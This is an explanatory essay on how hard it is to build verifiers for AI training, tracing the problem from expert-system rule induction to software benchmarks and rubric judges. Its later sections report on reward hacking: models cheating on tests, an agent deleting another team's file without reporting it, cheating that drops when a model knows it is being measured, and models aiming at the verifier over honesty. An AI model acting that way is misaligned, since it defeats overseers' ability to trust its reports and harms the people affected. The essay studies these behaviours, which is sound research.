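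Quinlan's main demonstration of ID3 was a chess problem: given a king and rook against a king and knight, decide whether the side with the knight would lose within three moves, counting each player's moves separately. Chess masters can take half a minute over such a position and occasionally get it wrong. Quinlan spent months writing a program for it by hand. ID3 then produced an equally accurate tree from 715 examples in 34 seconds, not counting the work of devising its 49 attributes. The tree ran five times faster than the handwritten program, but a chess master who looked at it could make no sense of any of it. The labels came from exhaustive calculation rather than from a master, so the result is evidence about the effort of writing rules, not about anyone's judgment.

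Michie later published figures for whole systems. XCON, a hand-written system that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital Equipment, had about 8,000 rules. It took 180 person-years to build and another 30 a year to maintain. GASOIL, an induced system that BP used in designing equipment to separate oil and gas, had 2,800 rules. It took one person-year to build and 0.1 a year to maintain. The two systems did different jobs, and a program can generate thousands of rules, so effort per rule is a poor measure of effort per unit of expertise. XCON was also unusually large. *Expert systems in UK business* puts the typical effort at between three person-months and two person-years, excluding maintenance, so GASOIL's one person-year looks fairly ordinary.

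In *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, Brian Bloomfield of the Open University doubted that induction removed the bottleneck at all. If experts cannot fully explain their expertise, he asked, why should they be any better at choosing a set of examples that covers it, or at naming the right attributes? He gave a commercial version of ID3 ten points on a graph, some of which lay on the line where *x* equals *y*. The program cut the graph into blocks and labelled each one yes or no, without discovering the rule "*x* equals *y*". Its blocks sorted the ten points correctly but would fail on many others.

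Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that experts' ability to supply good examples was "not an assumption, but a regular empirical finding", and cited the 1976 soybean run. The reply discloses that Michie was a director of the company that sold the program Bloomfield had tested. On the graph, they answered that no rule can go beyond the terms available for describing the cases, whether a person or a program writes it. Given the attribute "*x* equals *y*", the program will find the rule at once. That is true, but it concedes a good part of Bloomfield's point, because someone has to think of the attribute. Induction spares experts from saying how their considerations combine, but they still have to say what the considerations are.

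### Formulas that beat the experts they copied

One of Michie's examples was a system that a student, Helmut Braun, built to forecast the Dow Jones share index. Braun trained one version on a professional forecaster's past decisions and another on what the index had actually done. Michie expected the second to be more accurate. But psychologists had already found that even a formula trained only to imitate an expert can do better than the expert.

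In *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had each used personality-test profiles to rate 861 psychiatric patients as more likely neurotic or psychotic. For each clinician, he fitted a weighted sum of the test scores to the clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The formulas still predicted the diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians did, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28. Robyn Dawes found the same with a committee that admitted graduate students at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later judgments of the students, while a formula fitted to the committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.25.

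The explanation is that experts are inconsistent. They get tired, or give too much weight to something they happened to notice, and might rate the same profile differently next week. A formula keeps the expert's general policy and drops the lapses. Suppose that each rating is the formula's value plus an error that has nothing to do with the test scores or the true diagnosis. Then

*expert's correlation with the truth = formula's correlation with the truth × expert's correlation with the formula*

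If the expert's ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with the formula, and the formula has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth, the expert's ratings have a correlation of only 0.4 with the truth. The formula loses this advantage if the expert departs from it through insight rather than error, for instance when a clinician spots a rare combination of scores that a weighted sum cannot represent. In these studies, such insights evidently improved the experts' accuracy less than their lapses reduced it.

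A 1974 result by Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan casts doubt on the idea that the formulas extracted tacit knowledge the clinicians could not have put into words. They kept the same variables and made sure that each counted in the right direction, but otherwise chose the weights at random. On average, these formulas predicted about as well as the ones fitted to experts' judgments, and formulas with equal weights did better still. So the useful part of the experts' policy was mostly knowing which variables to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Experts can usually state that much, but they could not apply it consistently.

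This result supports the use of written criteria more than it supports Michie's view. A checklist with crude weights may be good enough when several measurements each point roughly one way. In the soybean diagnoses, however, the meaning of one symptom often depended on another, so much more of the experts' knowledge could be lost when they stated it as rules.

### Eighteen doctors and a weekend

Some people who built expert systems for a living thought researchers had exaggerated the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Cullen and Bryman asked in 1988 whether it was time to reassess it, and the British survey that Nwana and colleagues cite also suggested it was exaggerated. Alex d'Agapeyeff, whose company Expertech sold software for building expert systems, went further and said it was a mystery where the idea of the inarticulate expert had come from.

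D'Agapeyeff's most striking example, in *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, was an early experiment in which 18 general practitioners spent a weekend recording how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. They found that they could agree on draft rules once they had explicit ones to focus on. He admits that the drafts were "far from complete", and reports no test of them on patients. Jacobsen's rules would have looked just as promising at this stage, because they were explicit and a specialist endorsed them. Yet they got one diagnosis in six wrong, which became clear only when they were tested on several hundred diagnosed plants.

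D'Agapeyeff drew on about 2,000 sets of rules that his company and its customers had written, including some 3,000 rules that helped a Finnish bank decide on loans to farmers. He calls the evidence for their success mainly anecdotal, and says that all this recorded know-how was inferior in quality and quantity to that of a single expert. He claims only that experts can usually state enough to be useful for a narrow business task. He allows that some know-how is too intangible to program, and describes experts who expect to be able to explain how they use analogies but find that they can't when they try.

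In d'Agapeyeff's work, unprompted interviews went badly. Instead, the engineer drafted some rules and ran them on a case in front of the expert. The expert objected to the answer, and the objection often included a rule that nobody had heard before. For instance, one bank's experts said they would ignore a legal limit of £5,000 on small estates if the estate was worth £5,200, because the bank's safeguards made the difference unimportant. D'Agapeyeff found that almost anyone could criticise a rule more easily than write one. He and Michie disagreed about whether experts could state rules, but both relied on experts being better at judging something in front of them.

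### Labelling is not the same as writing criteria

In the soybean experiment, the experts' judgments proved more useful than their explanations. This favours answer keys, and verifiers that learn from experts' judgments, over verifiers that consist of written criteria. An answer key, like the radiologist's marks on scans, needs only the expert's labels. A lawyer who writes a rubric for memos has to state criteria, as Jacobsen had to state his rules, and can be expected to leave things out for the same reasons.

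Jacobsen's second attempt is somewhat encouraging for people who have to write criteria anyway. He went from 83% to 93% by revising his rules with the computer's help, much as d'Agapeyeff recommended. He could tell that he had improved, and that he was still behind, only because he could test the rules on hundreds of plants with known diagnoses. The author of a rubric needs similar test cases, such as memos that senior lawyers have already marked.

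Marks on legal memos would be less reusable than the soybean labels were. Each plant had one of a short list of diseases, so a single label was enough to check any future answer about that plant, whereas a mark on one memo doesn't establish whether the next memo is right. The soybean program also started from a fixed list of observations that a grower could make reliably, such as leaf spots with yellow halos, and few criteria for a legal memo are as easy to apply.

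Learned rules can also be right for odd reasons. The program's rule for purple seed stain had two alternative sets of conditions, one of which did not mention the colour purple and required only normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size. Those conditions were enough to identify the disease among the soybeans in the study, but they would misdiagnose any other seed problem that fitted them. A soybean plant's symptoms do not depend on the rule used to diagnose it, but a model in training changes its work in response to the score. If a learned verifier relied on a similar coincidence, such as good memos in the sample happening to be long, training would push the model towards writing long memos.

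## How much work is a verifier when a program can test the result?

Verifiers should be easiest to write for software, because a program can run another program and compare what it does with what it should do. The comparison takes seconds, and thousands can run at once. Programmers were also writing such tests long before anyone trained a model on them. If verifiers take a lot of work to write even for software, verifiers for legal memos will probably be harder.

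A verifier for a small enough change is trivial to write. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a recorded discussion among staff at Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks, technical head Ege Erdil gives the example of raising a password's maximum length from eight characters to 16. The model has to change one number, and five or six trial passwords will show whether it did. But a user might also paste a long document into the password box by mistake and freeze the website, and few people would think to test for that. Larger programs have many such cases.

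### One task at Mechanize

Mechanize employs about 35 people and sells software-engineering tasks that AI laboratories use to train or measure models. According to Mechanize's page for job applicants, one engineer is responsible for each task from start to finish, and a typical task takes about a week.

The engineer first looks for something that current models do badly. New staff tend to underestimate the models, so the company advises them to make their first idea ten times harder. The best tasks are difficult in several ways at once. For instance, a model might have to find a subtle fault in how a page displays while getting the details from a simulated colleague.

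Next the engineer writes a first verifier, has models attempt the task many times, and studies the records to find out why attempts failed. The task is working as intended if the model lacked the skill, but if the verifier was at fault, the engineer repairs it and runs the models again. Each round is slow because the attempts are long. Mechanize reports that the first version of a verifier is very rarely good enough, and that most of the effort goes into making it "robust, fair, and deterministic". Roughly, a verifier is robust if a model cannot pass without doing the work, fair if a model can pass using only the information available to it, and deterministic if the same work always gets the same score.

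In one unfair task, the model's instructions were to push its work to the main branch when it finished, which was supposed to mean adding its changes to the official copy of the code. The model copied the whole project and pushed to the main branch of its own copy. The verifier checked the official copy, found no changes and gave a score of zero. The engineer knew which copy was intended and had not noticed that the instructions didn't specify it.

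MYCIN's builders revised their rules in much the same way, by testing and fixing them. At Mechanize, though, the engineer is usually also the expert, so there is no need to interview one. Engineers there also spend little of their week typing, because coding models write most of the code, including the tests, and help analyse the attempts.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in this account, since its business depends on laboratories believing that good verifiers are hard to make. Other organisations' audits of public benchmarks give the claim some support.

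### Tests or a model judge

Mechanize usually combines executable tests with a model judge given a rubric, because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Tests are reliable, but the company finds that they make the instructions too prescriptive. Model judges are more flexible but can give the same work different scores.

Tests can fail working code because they refer to things by their exact names. Suppose the task is to let customers search their past orders by date. The test sends the website a request that includes a start date. If the request labels that date "from" and the model's code expects "start_date", the search fails, even though it would work for a customer. The engineer can prevent this by putting the name in the instructions. But a thorough set of tests relies on dozens of such names, and instructions that include them all amount to a design for the feature, so the model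 gets no practice in designing anything.

A model judge could read the code, see what the date is called and try the search. But it might pass the work on one reading and fail it on the next. If the judge happens to score one of two equally good attempts higher, training shifts the model being trained towards that attempt.

Erdil says that about a year earlier, most software tasks came with a list of specific requirements. These tasks were easy to verify, and they were hard enough to be useful because models often failed to meet the requirements. Models now follow such lists well, so a useful task has to leave more for the model to work out. This has made verifiers for software tasks harder to write.

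### Two faulty tests

In Erdil's example of a false reject, the model has to add a field at the bottom of an application form where applicants can describe their background. The test operates the page through a browser and finds the field by its test ID, a label in the page's code that users never see. If the programmer who originally built the field gave it the ID "extra-info" and the model uses "about-you", the test won't find the model's field and will fail it even though it works.

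The engineer could add the ID to the instructions, but no customer asking for the field would mention it. The test could instead type into the last text box on the form, which works unless a model reasonably splits the field in two.

In the false accept, a model builds a pop-up window where a user types some text and saves it. An ordinary test opens the pop-up, enters text, clicks "save" and checks that the website has stored the text. The model's pop-up passes this test. But if a user selects the text by dragging the mouse to the right and releases the button outside the pop-up, the model's code treats this as a click outside the window and closes it. When the user opens it again, the text is gone. Erdil has seen this fault often.

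Anyone who loses a paragraph this way will notice immediately and can then easily state the missing requirement, which is that a drag that starts inside the pop-up must not close it. Thinking of that requirement beforehand is the hard part. D'Agapeyeff's bankers similarly mentioned their exception for small estates only when they saw a program give a wrong answer. The test is also awkward to program, because the pointer has to follow a path that depends on the layout of the page, but any competent engineer can manage that.

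The engineer has no obvious point at which to stop looking for such cases. Erdil compares the problem to searching for security holes in a complicated program. Someone who finds none in ten hours of testing can be fairly confident of finding none in the next ten or twenty hours, but not in the next 10,000.

### When a reference already exists

Some software has a reference, an existing program whose behaviour is correct by definition or close enough. *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) describes a task with such a reference, which Mechanize published as an example of careful verification. A model has 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance, a handheld Nintendo console. An emulator is a program that imitates a machine closely enough to run its software.

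The console has no clock and no source of randomness. If two people start the same game and press the same buttons at the same moments, they see exactly the same pictures. The verifier relies on this:

1. Someone plays the first few levels of a game, and a program records each button press and its timing.
2. The verifier feeds the recording to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, an established emulator that experts consider one of the most accurate.
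3. A program compares the two sets of pictures, frame by frame.

The verifier also compares the sound and runs existing open-source tests of how the hardware behaves. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that the recorded games count for most of the overall score.

Mechanize did not have to write down what a correct emulator does, because Mesen2's developers had already put that into code. Mesen2 works like an answer key with an entry for every frame. The key is slightly imperfect, because a model's emulator would lose marks wherever it reproduced the console more faithfully than Mesen2 does.

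The engineers still had to decide what to record. Models rarely play the games when they test their own emulators. Most just let a game start up, so their emulators tend to start games well and go wrong once someone plays. Stephen Yang, who built the task, says that scores would be much higher if the verifier checked only whether games start. Knowing that people want an emulator for playing games took no special expertise, but someone had to build that into the verifier. Making the recordings takes little work. Yang estimates that a person can play through a whole game in about half an hour, whereas a model might use dozens or even hundreds of dollars of computing to produce a much shorter recording.

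The engineers also left out the few games whose cartridges contain extra hardware, such as a sunlight sensor. Real consoles can run those games, but a model can get full marks without supporting them.

Few software tasks come with a reference this good. A company that moves an old system into a new programming language can get the right answers from the old system, but if it wants a feature nobody has built before, it has to specify what the feature should do.

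### Borrowed tests

Laboratories can also save labour by reusing tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. Programmers who work on open-source software, which anyone may read and modify, often discuss it publicly on the website GitHub. Someone reports a fault in a post called an issue. Someone else proposes a change to the code, called a pull request, often with tests attached. The people who run the project, called maintainers, decide whether to merge the change into the official version.

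SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, takes its problems from 12 such projects. The issue becomes the model's instructions, and the tests from the pull request, which the model is not shown, become the verifier. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. The others passed both times and check that the model's change doesn't break code that already worked.

A program can collect tasks like these with very little human work. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a pipeline called SWE-rebench that started with 450,000 pull requests and kept 21,336. Among other checks, it discarded pull requests without tests and ran the remaining tests to confirm that the original fix made failing tests pass. Another pipeline, SWE-smith, plants faults in working code, much as line 112 was altered in the bookkeeping task, and keeps the faults that make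 an existing test fail. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its models on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. At Mechanize's rate of a week per task, writing them all by hand would have taken nearly 500 person-years, more than twice what XCON took to build.

However, the programmers wrote these tests to protect their own solution from later changes, not to judge other people's. They had no reason to avoid relying on names that only they knew, or to anticipate every way a different solution could go wrong.

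OpenAI tried to remove the bad problems in 2024. It had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers looking at each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The results became a standard way of comparing coding models. Then OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second review. It covered the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

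- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests insisted on details of the original solution. For one problem, they import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A model that fixes the fault without creating a function of that name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered things that the instructions never asked for. One pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the instructions describe only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.
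- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model had trouble solving, and faulty tests are one cause of such trouble. Still, 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, or about 16% of the full 500, and all 82 had passed a review by three engineers. Evidently, experts have difficulty spotting a false reject just by reading the tests. The flaw is much easier to see when a correct solution fails, and models produced far fewer such solutions in 2024.

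Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the software's release notes, so the verifier was rewarding memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation a few months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how OpenAI screened the 731 public tasks automatically and looked closely at the 286 that seemed suspect. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27% of the benchmark) to be broken, while a separate team of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34%) to be broken. The engineers were more than twice as likely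 as the agents to pick incomplete tests as a task's main problem. OpenAI concluded that companies should have experienced developers write new tasks specifically for benchmarks. It also found that AI now makes flaws much easier to detect, so checking tasks may be taking less work.

### What maintainers think of passing work

These audits found mostly false rejects, which are easier to find because a good solution fails. When a verifier passes bad work, nothing draws attention to it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) describes one way bad work can pass. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so a model can break something those files don't cover and still pass.

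METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates how common false accepts are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Of these, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. Without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it.

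The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest score anyone could expect, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The models' average score was 35 percentage points lower under the maintainers than under the tests before this adjustment, and 24 points lower after it. Even allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

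They said some patches did not fix the reported fault, and others fixed it but broke other code. These are clear false accepts, and better tests could have caught many of them. Other patches worked, but their code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure.

METR warns against reading this as a limit on what models can do. Each model had one attempt, while human contributors normally revise their work after a review, and the newest model in the study dates from 2025. Later models may well write code that maintainers like better, but the same tests would still pass bad patches from any model that wrote them.

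On average, the maintainers thought the human patches were about 90% of the way to being ready, so their disagreements with the earlier decisions were mostly about finishing touches. Anyone writing a verifier for those finishing touches would have to decide which maintainer's judgment to use.

METR found very few false rejects. The 31 failed patches covered 27 issues, and only one of these issues had tests that rejected a patch a maintainer would accept. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, but OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are likely to be concentrated there. METR's sample was also small, and some of its patches came from weaker models, which fail more often because their code is wrong. As models improve and make fewer mistakes, faulty verifiers should cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

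### What a task costs

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build environments, and published the results with Epoch AI in January 2026. Several interviewees said a task usually cost $200 to $2,000. Complex software tasks could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Contracts often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a quarter, or more than a million. Buyers who wanted exclusive use paid four or five times as much.

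An engineer who earns $150,000 a year makes nearly $3,000 a week. Mechanize must therefore charge more than the usual price for each task, unless it sells the same task to several customers.

Mechanize has argued that laboratories ought to pay more. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compared the price of a task with the cost of the computing power that a laboratory uses when it trains on it. They measured this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes:

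1. An attempt at a task would soon take about 500,000 tokens. The average at the time was around 100,000, and attempts were getting five times longer each year.
2. The AI company xAI charged $15 per million tokens for the output of its Grok 4 model, so one attempt would cost $7.50.
3. Training might use 64 attempts at each task, which comes to $480.
4. A laboratory might use the task five times over various training runs, which makes $2,400.

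They argued that spending $2,400 on training with a $100 task makes no sense, because a poor task wastes most of the computing. They predicted that laboratories would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumptions. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, the same calculation gives $480 over the task's lifetime. The $15 is also a retail price, so it is a fair measure of what a laboratory gives up only if customers would otherwise have bought that computing power. A high computing bill shows that a laboratory can afford better tasks, but not how much a task improves when the laboratory spends more on it.

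The prediction was convenient for a company that sells expensive tasks, and the evidence for it is mixed. Most prices in the interviews, about five months later, were lower than predicted. In the recorded 2026 discussion, Yang said laboratories still buy cheaper tasks in bulk for training and spend more on those they use to measure models.

### Expertise and engineering

Only some of this effort goes into putting knowledge into words. The rest is engineering that would be needed even if everyone agreed on what good work was.

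| Part of the work | Mostly |
|---|---|
| Copying a website or installing old versions of software | Engineering |
| Making sure that the same work gets the same score twice | Engineering, unless a model judge does the scoring |
| Hiding the original fix, which models sometimes find in a project's records | Engineering |
| Working out what the instructions have to mention | Articulation |
| Listing what people will do with the finished software | Articulation |
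| Stating a project's conventions | Articulation |
| Deciding when a model should stop and ask | Articulation |

The engineering can be expensive. Kourabi and Patel report that a copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. But a laboratory can use one copy for hundreds of tasks. Expert systems had no close equivalent to this cost, since they could ask the user for facts.

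Outside software, different people often do the two kinds of work. Kourabi and Patel describe engineers who build the environments, while doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design the tasks, write model solutions and specify how to score them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not especially hard, but managing them and checking the quality of their work was. Interviewees also said that it takes many rounds of repair to stop models from getting high scores without doing the work. Some repairs are engineering, such as blocking access to the original fix, and others require a better statement of the task's purpose.

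Most of what programmers have to put into words is easier to state than what knowledge engineers asked of experts. A programmer can say that a project keeps all its import statements at the top of each file, or that dragging must not close a pop-up, but may not think of it until a model gets it wrong. Repeated attempts by models bring out this kind of knowledge well because they keep producing mistakes for the programmer to react to.

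Whether a model stops to ask at the right times is harder to verify. Erdil points out that an employee who never consults a manager is a liability, but so is one who asks about every small decision. Some users are happy for a model to change the official copy of their code without permission, and others would be furious. Even a small change in the situation can reverse the right choice. Erdil says that for the parts of software engineering that depend on taste and judgment, it is often impossible to write a good enough verifier, so companies build tasks around the abilities they can measure.

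## Why does training against a verifier make its errors costly?

A wrong rule in an expert system does harm only when a case fits it. If one of MYCIN's rules was wrong about a rare organism, the program would give bad advice only about the few patients with that organism, and the error wouldn't make the organism more common. Training a model against a verifier, by contrast, both uncovers the verifier's errors and makes them more frequent. The model makes thousands of attempts, some of them odd, and whenever one scores higher than it deserves, training makes similar attempts more likely.

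Training against a flawed verifier can lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, point out that scoring errors only add noise when the set of answers is fixed, but during training they give the model an incentive to exploit them. They tested a model judge that scores answers to questions about images. It judged 95.0% of the criteria correctly on ordinary answers, but gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time on wrong answers built to fool it.

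Their verifier uses an ordinary program for criteria that have a definite answer. The model only copies out what the response says, and the program compares it with the correct value. When the researchers removed the program and let the model judge every criterion, accuracy on ordinary answers was 95.3%, if anything slightly better than before, but the rate of undeserved credit on the deceptive answers rose to 21.2%. MYCIN's builders checked their rules on ordinary cases, and a test of that kind would have favoured the version of the verifier that was easier to fool.

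### What share of the rewards goes to exploits?

Suppose that a model solves a hard task honestly in 2% of its attempts, and in another 1% it gets past the verifier by exploiting a flaw. The verifier passes 3% of all attempts, and a third of those are exploits. In general,

*share of rewarded attempts that are exploits = exploit rate ÷ (honest success rate + exploit rate)*

The same flaw, exploited equally often, matters much less on an easier task:

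| Honest success rate | Exploit rate | Share of rewarded attempts that are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 3% |
| 2% | 1% | 33% |
| 0% | 1% | 100% |

Training also reinforces each exploit more strongly on a hard task. If one attempt in a group of eight exploits the flaw and the other seven fail, the average score is 0.125 and the exploit has an advantage of +0.875. If five of the others had succeeded, its advantage would have been only +0.25.

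Harder tasks therefore need more exact verifiers. To limit exploits to 5% of the rewarded attempts, a laboratory can tolerate an exploit rate of about 1.6% on the easier task but only 0.1% on the harder one. This is a problem because laboratories want hard tasks. False rejects increase the exploits' share of rewarded attempts further. If the verifier for the harder task also rejects half of the honest solutions, that share rises from a third to a half.

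These figures describe only the start of training. The exploit rate will probably rise, because training reinforces an exploit as much as a correct solution, and one exploit may work on many tasks that each need a different correct solution. But the exploits' share can fall if the model gets better at the task itself quickly enough.

Tests of finished models show that the shares in the table are realistic. For *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited the records. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. If the models had been trained on these scores, more than a third of the rewards would have gone to cheating.

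### Errors at the top of the scale

Many verifiers give a range of scores rather than a pass or a fail, and then some errors matter far more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a common form of training that penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. The best possible balance between score and penalty has a known form:

*new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score ÷ β)*

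The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If it is 0.1, training boosts an answer that scores 1.0 by 2.7 times as much as one that scores 0.9, and by about 150 times as much as one that scores 0.5. The model will soon rarely give the answer that scores 0.5, so it matters little whether the verifier ranked that answer correctly among other mediocre ones. But if a bad answer scores 1.0, the model will give it often.

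Zhang and colleagues calculated how different scoring errors would affect the quality of a model's answers. When the scores put the best answers in reverse order, quality looked acceptable while the model stayed close to its starting point, then collapsed as it moved further away. When the scores ranked only the best tenth of answers correctly, the model still came close to the best achievable quality after moving a moderate distance.

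They then tried to make rubrics better at distinguishing between high-scoring answers. The language model GPT-4.1 wrote a first rubric for each question, compared the two highest-scoring answers from a pool, and turned the difference between them into a new or sharper criterion. In one medical example, two good answers about a patient with serious symptoms were tied until the rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

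The researchers trained a small model on each set of rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger version of the same model. With the first rubrics, the small model's answers won 21.7% of the comparisons in health and 37.2% in finance. With rubrics that GPT-4.1 had refined on excellent answers from a variety of models, they won 34.4% and 49.6%. With longer training, the model trained on the first rubrics peaked early and then rapidly got worse. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

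The rubrics were least accurate when comparing strong answers. The first rubrics agreed with the final judge on which of two weak answers was better 66% of the time, but for two strong answers they agreed only 40% of the time. That figure is below half because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors. Refining the rubrics on the varied answers raised it to only 48%.

GPT-4.1 also judged which answers won. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, so that the rubrics and the final judgments would reflect the same standard. A law firm would have to get the standard from its lawyers, who would have to explain what makes an excellent memo better than a very good one. That is probably harder than explaining what is wrong with a poor one.

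### Rubric scores that rise while answers get worse

A rubric score can be wrong because the model judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these causes by training the same model against a weak judge and a strong one. A panel of three leading models checked the results. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as satisfied.

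With the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of these new credits in medicine near the start of training and 65% by the end, while with the strong judge the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The proportions of these mistakes were similar for both judges, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

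The strong judge did not solve the other problem. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they included, so a model could raise its score by adding more.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal in medical advice. Training raised a small model's score on the kind of rubric used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians, which training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One of them required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

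The paper attributes much of the loss to the way rubrics add up points. If a reminder to drink water earns as much as correctly recognising an emergency, a model can make up for missing the emergency with a few easy reminders. The researchers regrouped the criteria so that those in a group counted only if the answer met all of them. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria. Cutting the answers' length by 42% recovered almost none of it. The researchers' full method, which also cancels a group's points for specified failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's.

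*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found a similar trade-off within the rubric, where the scores for some aspects of quality fell as the total rose.

A rubric has to reflect which criteria can make up for which, as the soybean rules did by separating crucial parts from confirming ones. Its author has to learn this from experts, along with the criteria. If the author guesses badly instead, training can teach the model to neglect whatever is difficult.

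The damage varies by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two model judges compared answers without a rubric. Both usually preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine, but almost always preferred the trained model's in creative and other writing. They disagreed in science. Models also applied the physicians' criteria, so the results are clearer evidence of a conflict between standards than of harm to patients.

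### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which a model cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

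| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst scores is far too large to be chance, and the low rates show that a model can go through a lot of reinforcement learning without cheating at every opportunity.

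Cheating rates depend heavily on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents based on six leading models that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round. A low rate in a test may not carry over to other work. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, chose an environment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was known to cheat. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the instructions mentioned that the environment measured behaviour, while the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

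Models can also learn to aim for whatever the verifier rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the verifier rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

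| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the verifier reward completion | Broke it when they had the verifier reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly put what they predicted the verifier would reward ahead of what users or developers wanted, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

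If a verifier is always right, a model that aims to pass it behaves exactly like one that aims to do the task, so training favors neither. Their behavior differs only where the verifier is wrong. A model that considers what the verifier probably checks can look for these errors, so the exploit rate in the arithmetic above need not depend on the model finding them by chance.

### Repairing a verifier

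People who build verifiers expect to find flaws and fix them. Brown (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk from the AI company Prime Intellect, says that some weaknesses become visible only once training starts. Brown therefore includes small training runs in the usual cycle of attempts and repairs when designing the environment. Model judges can help to read the attempts, since they can often recognise exploits that people find obvious in hindsight.

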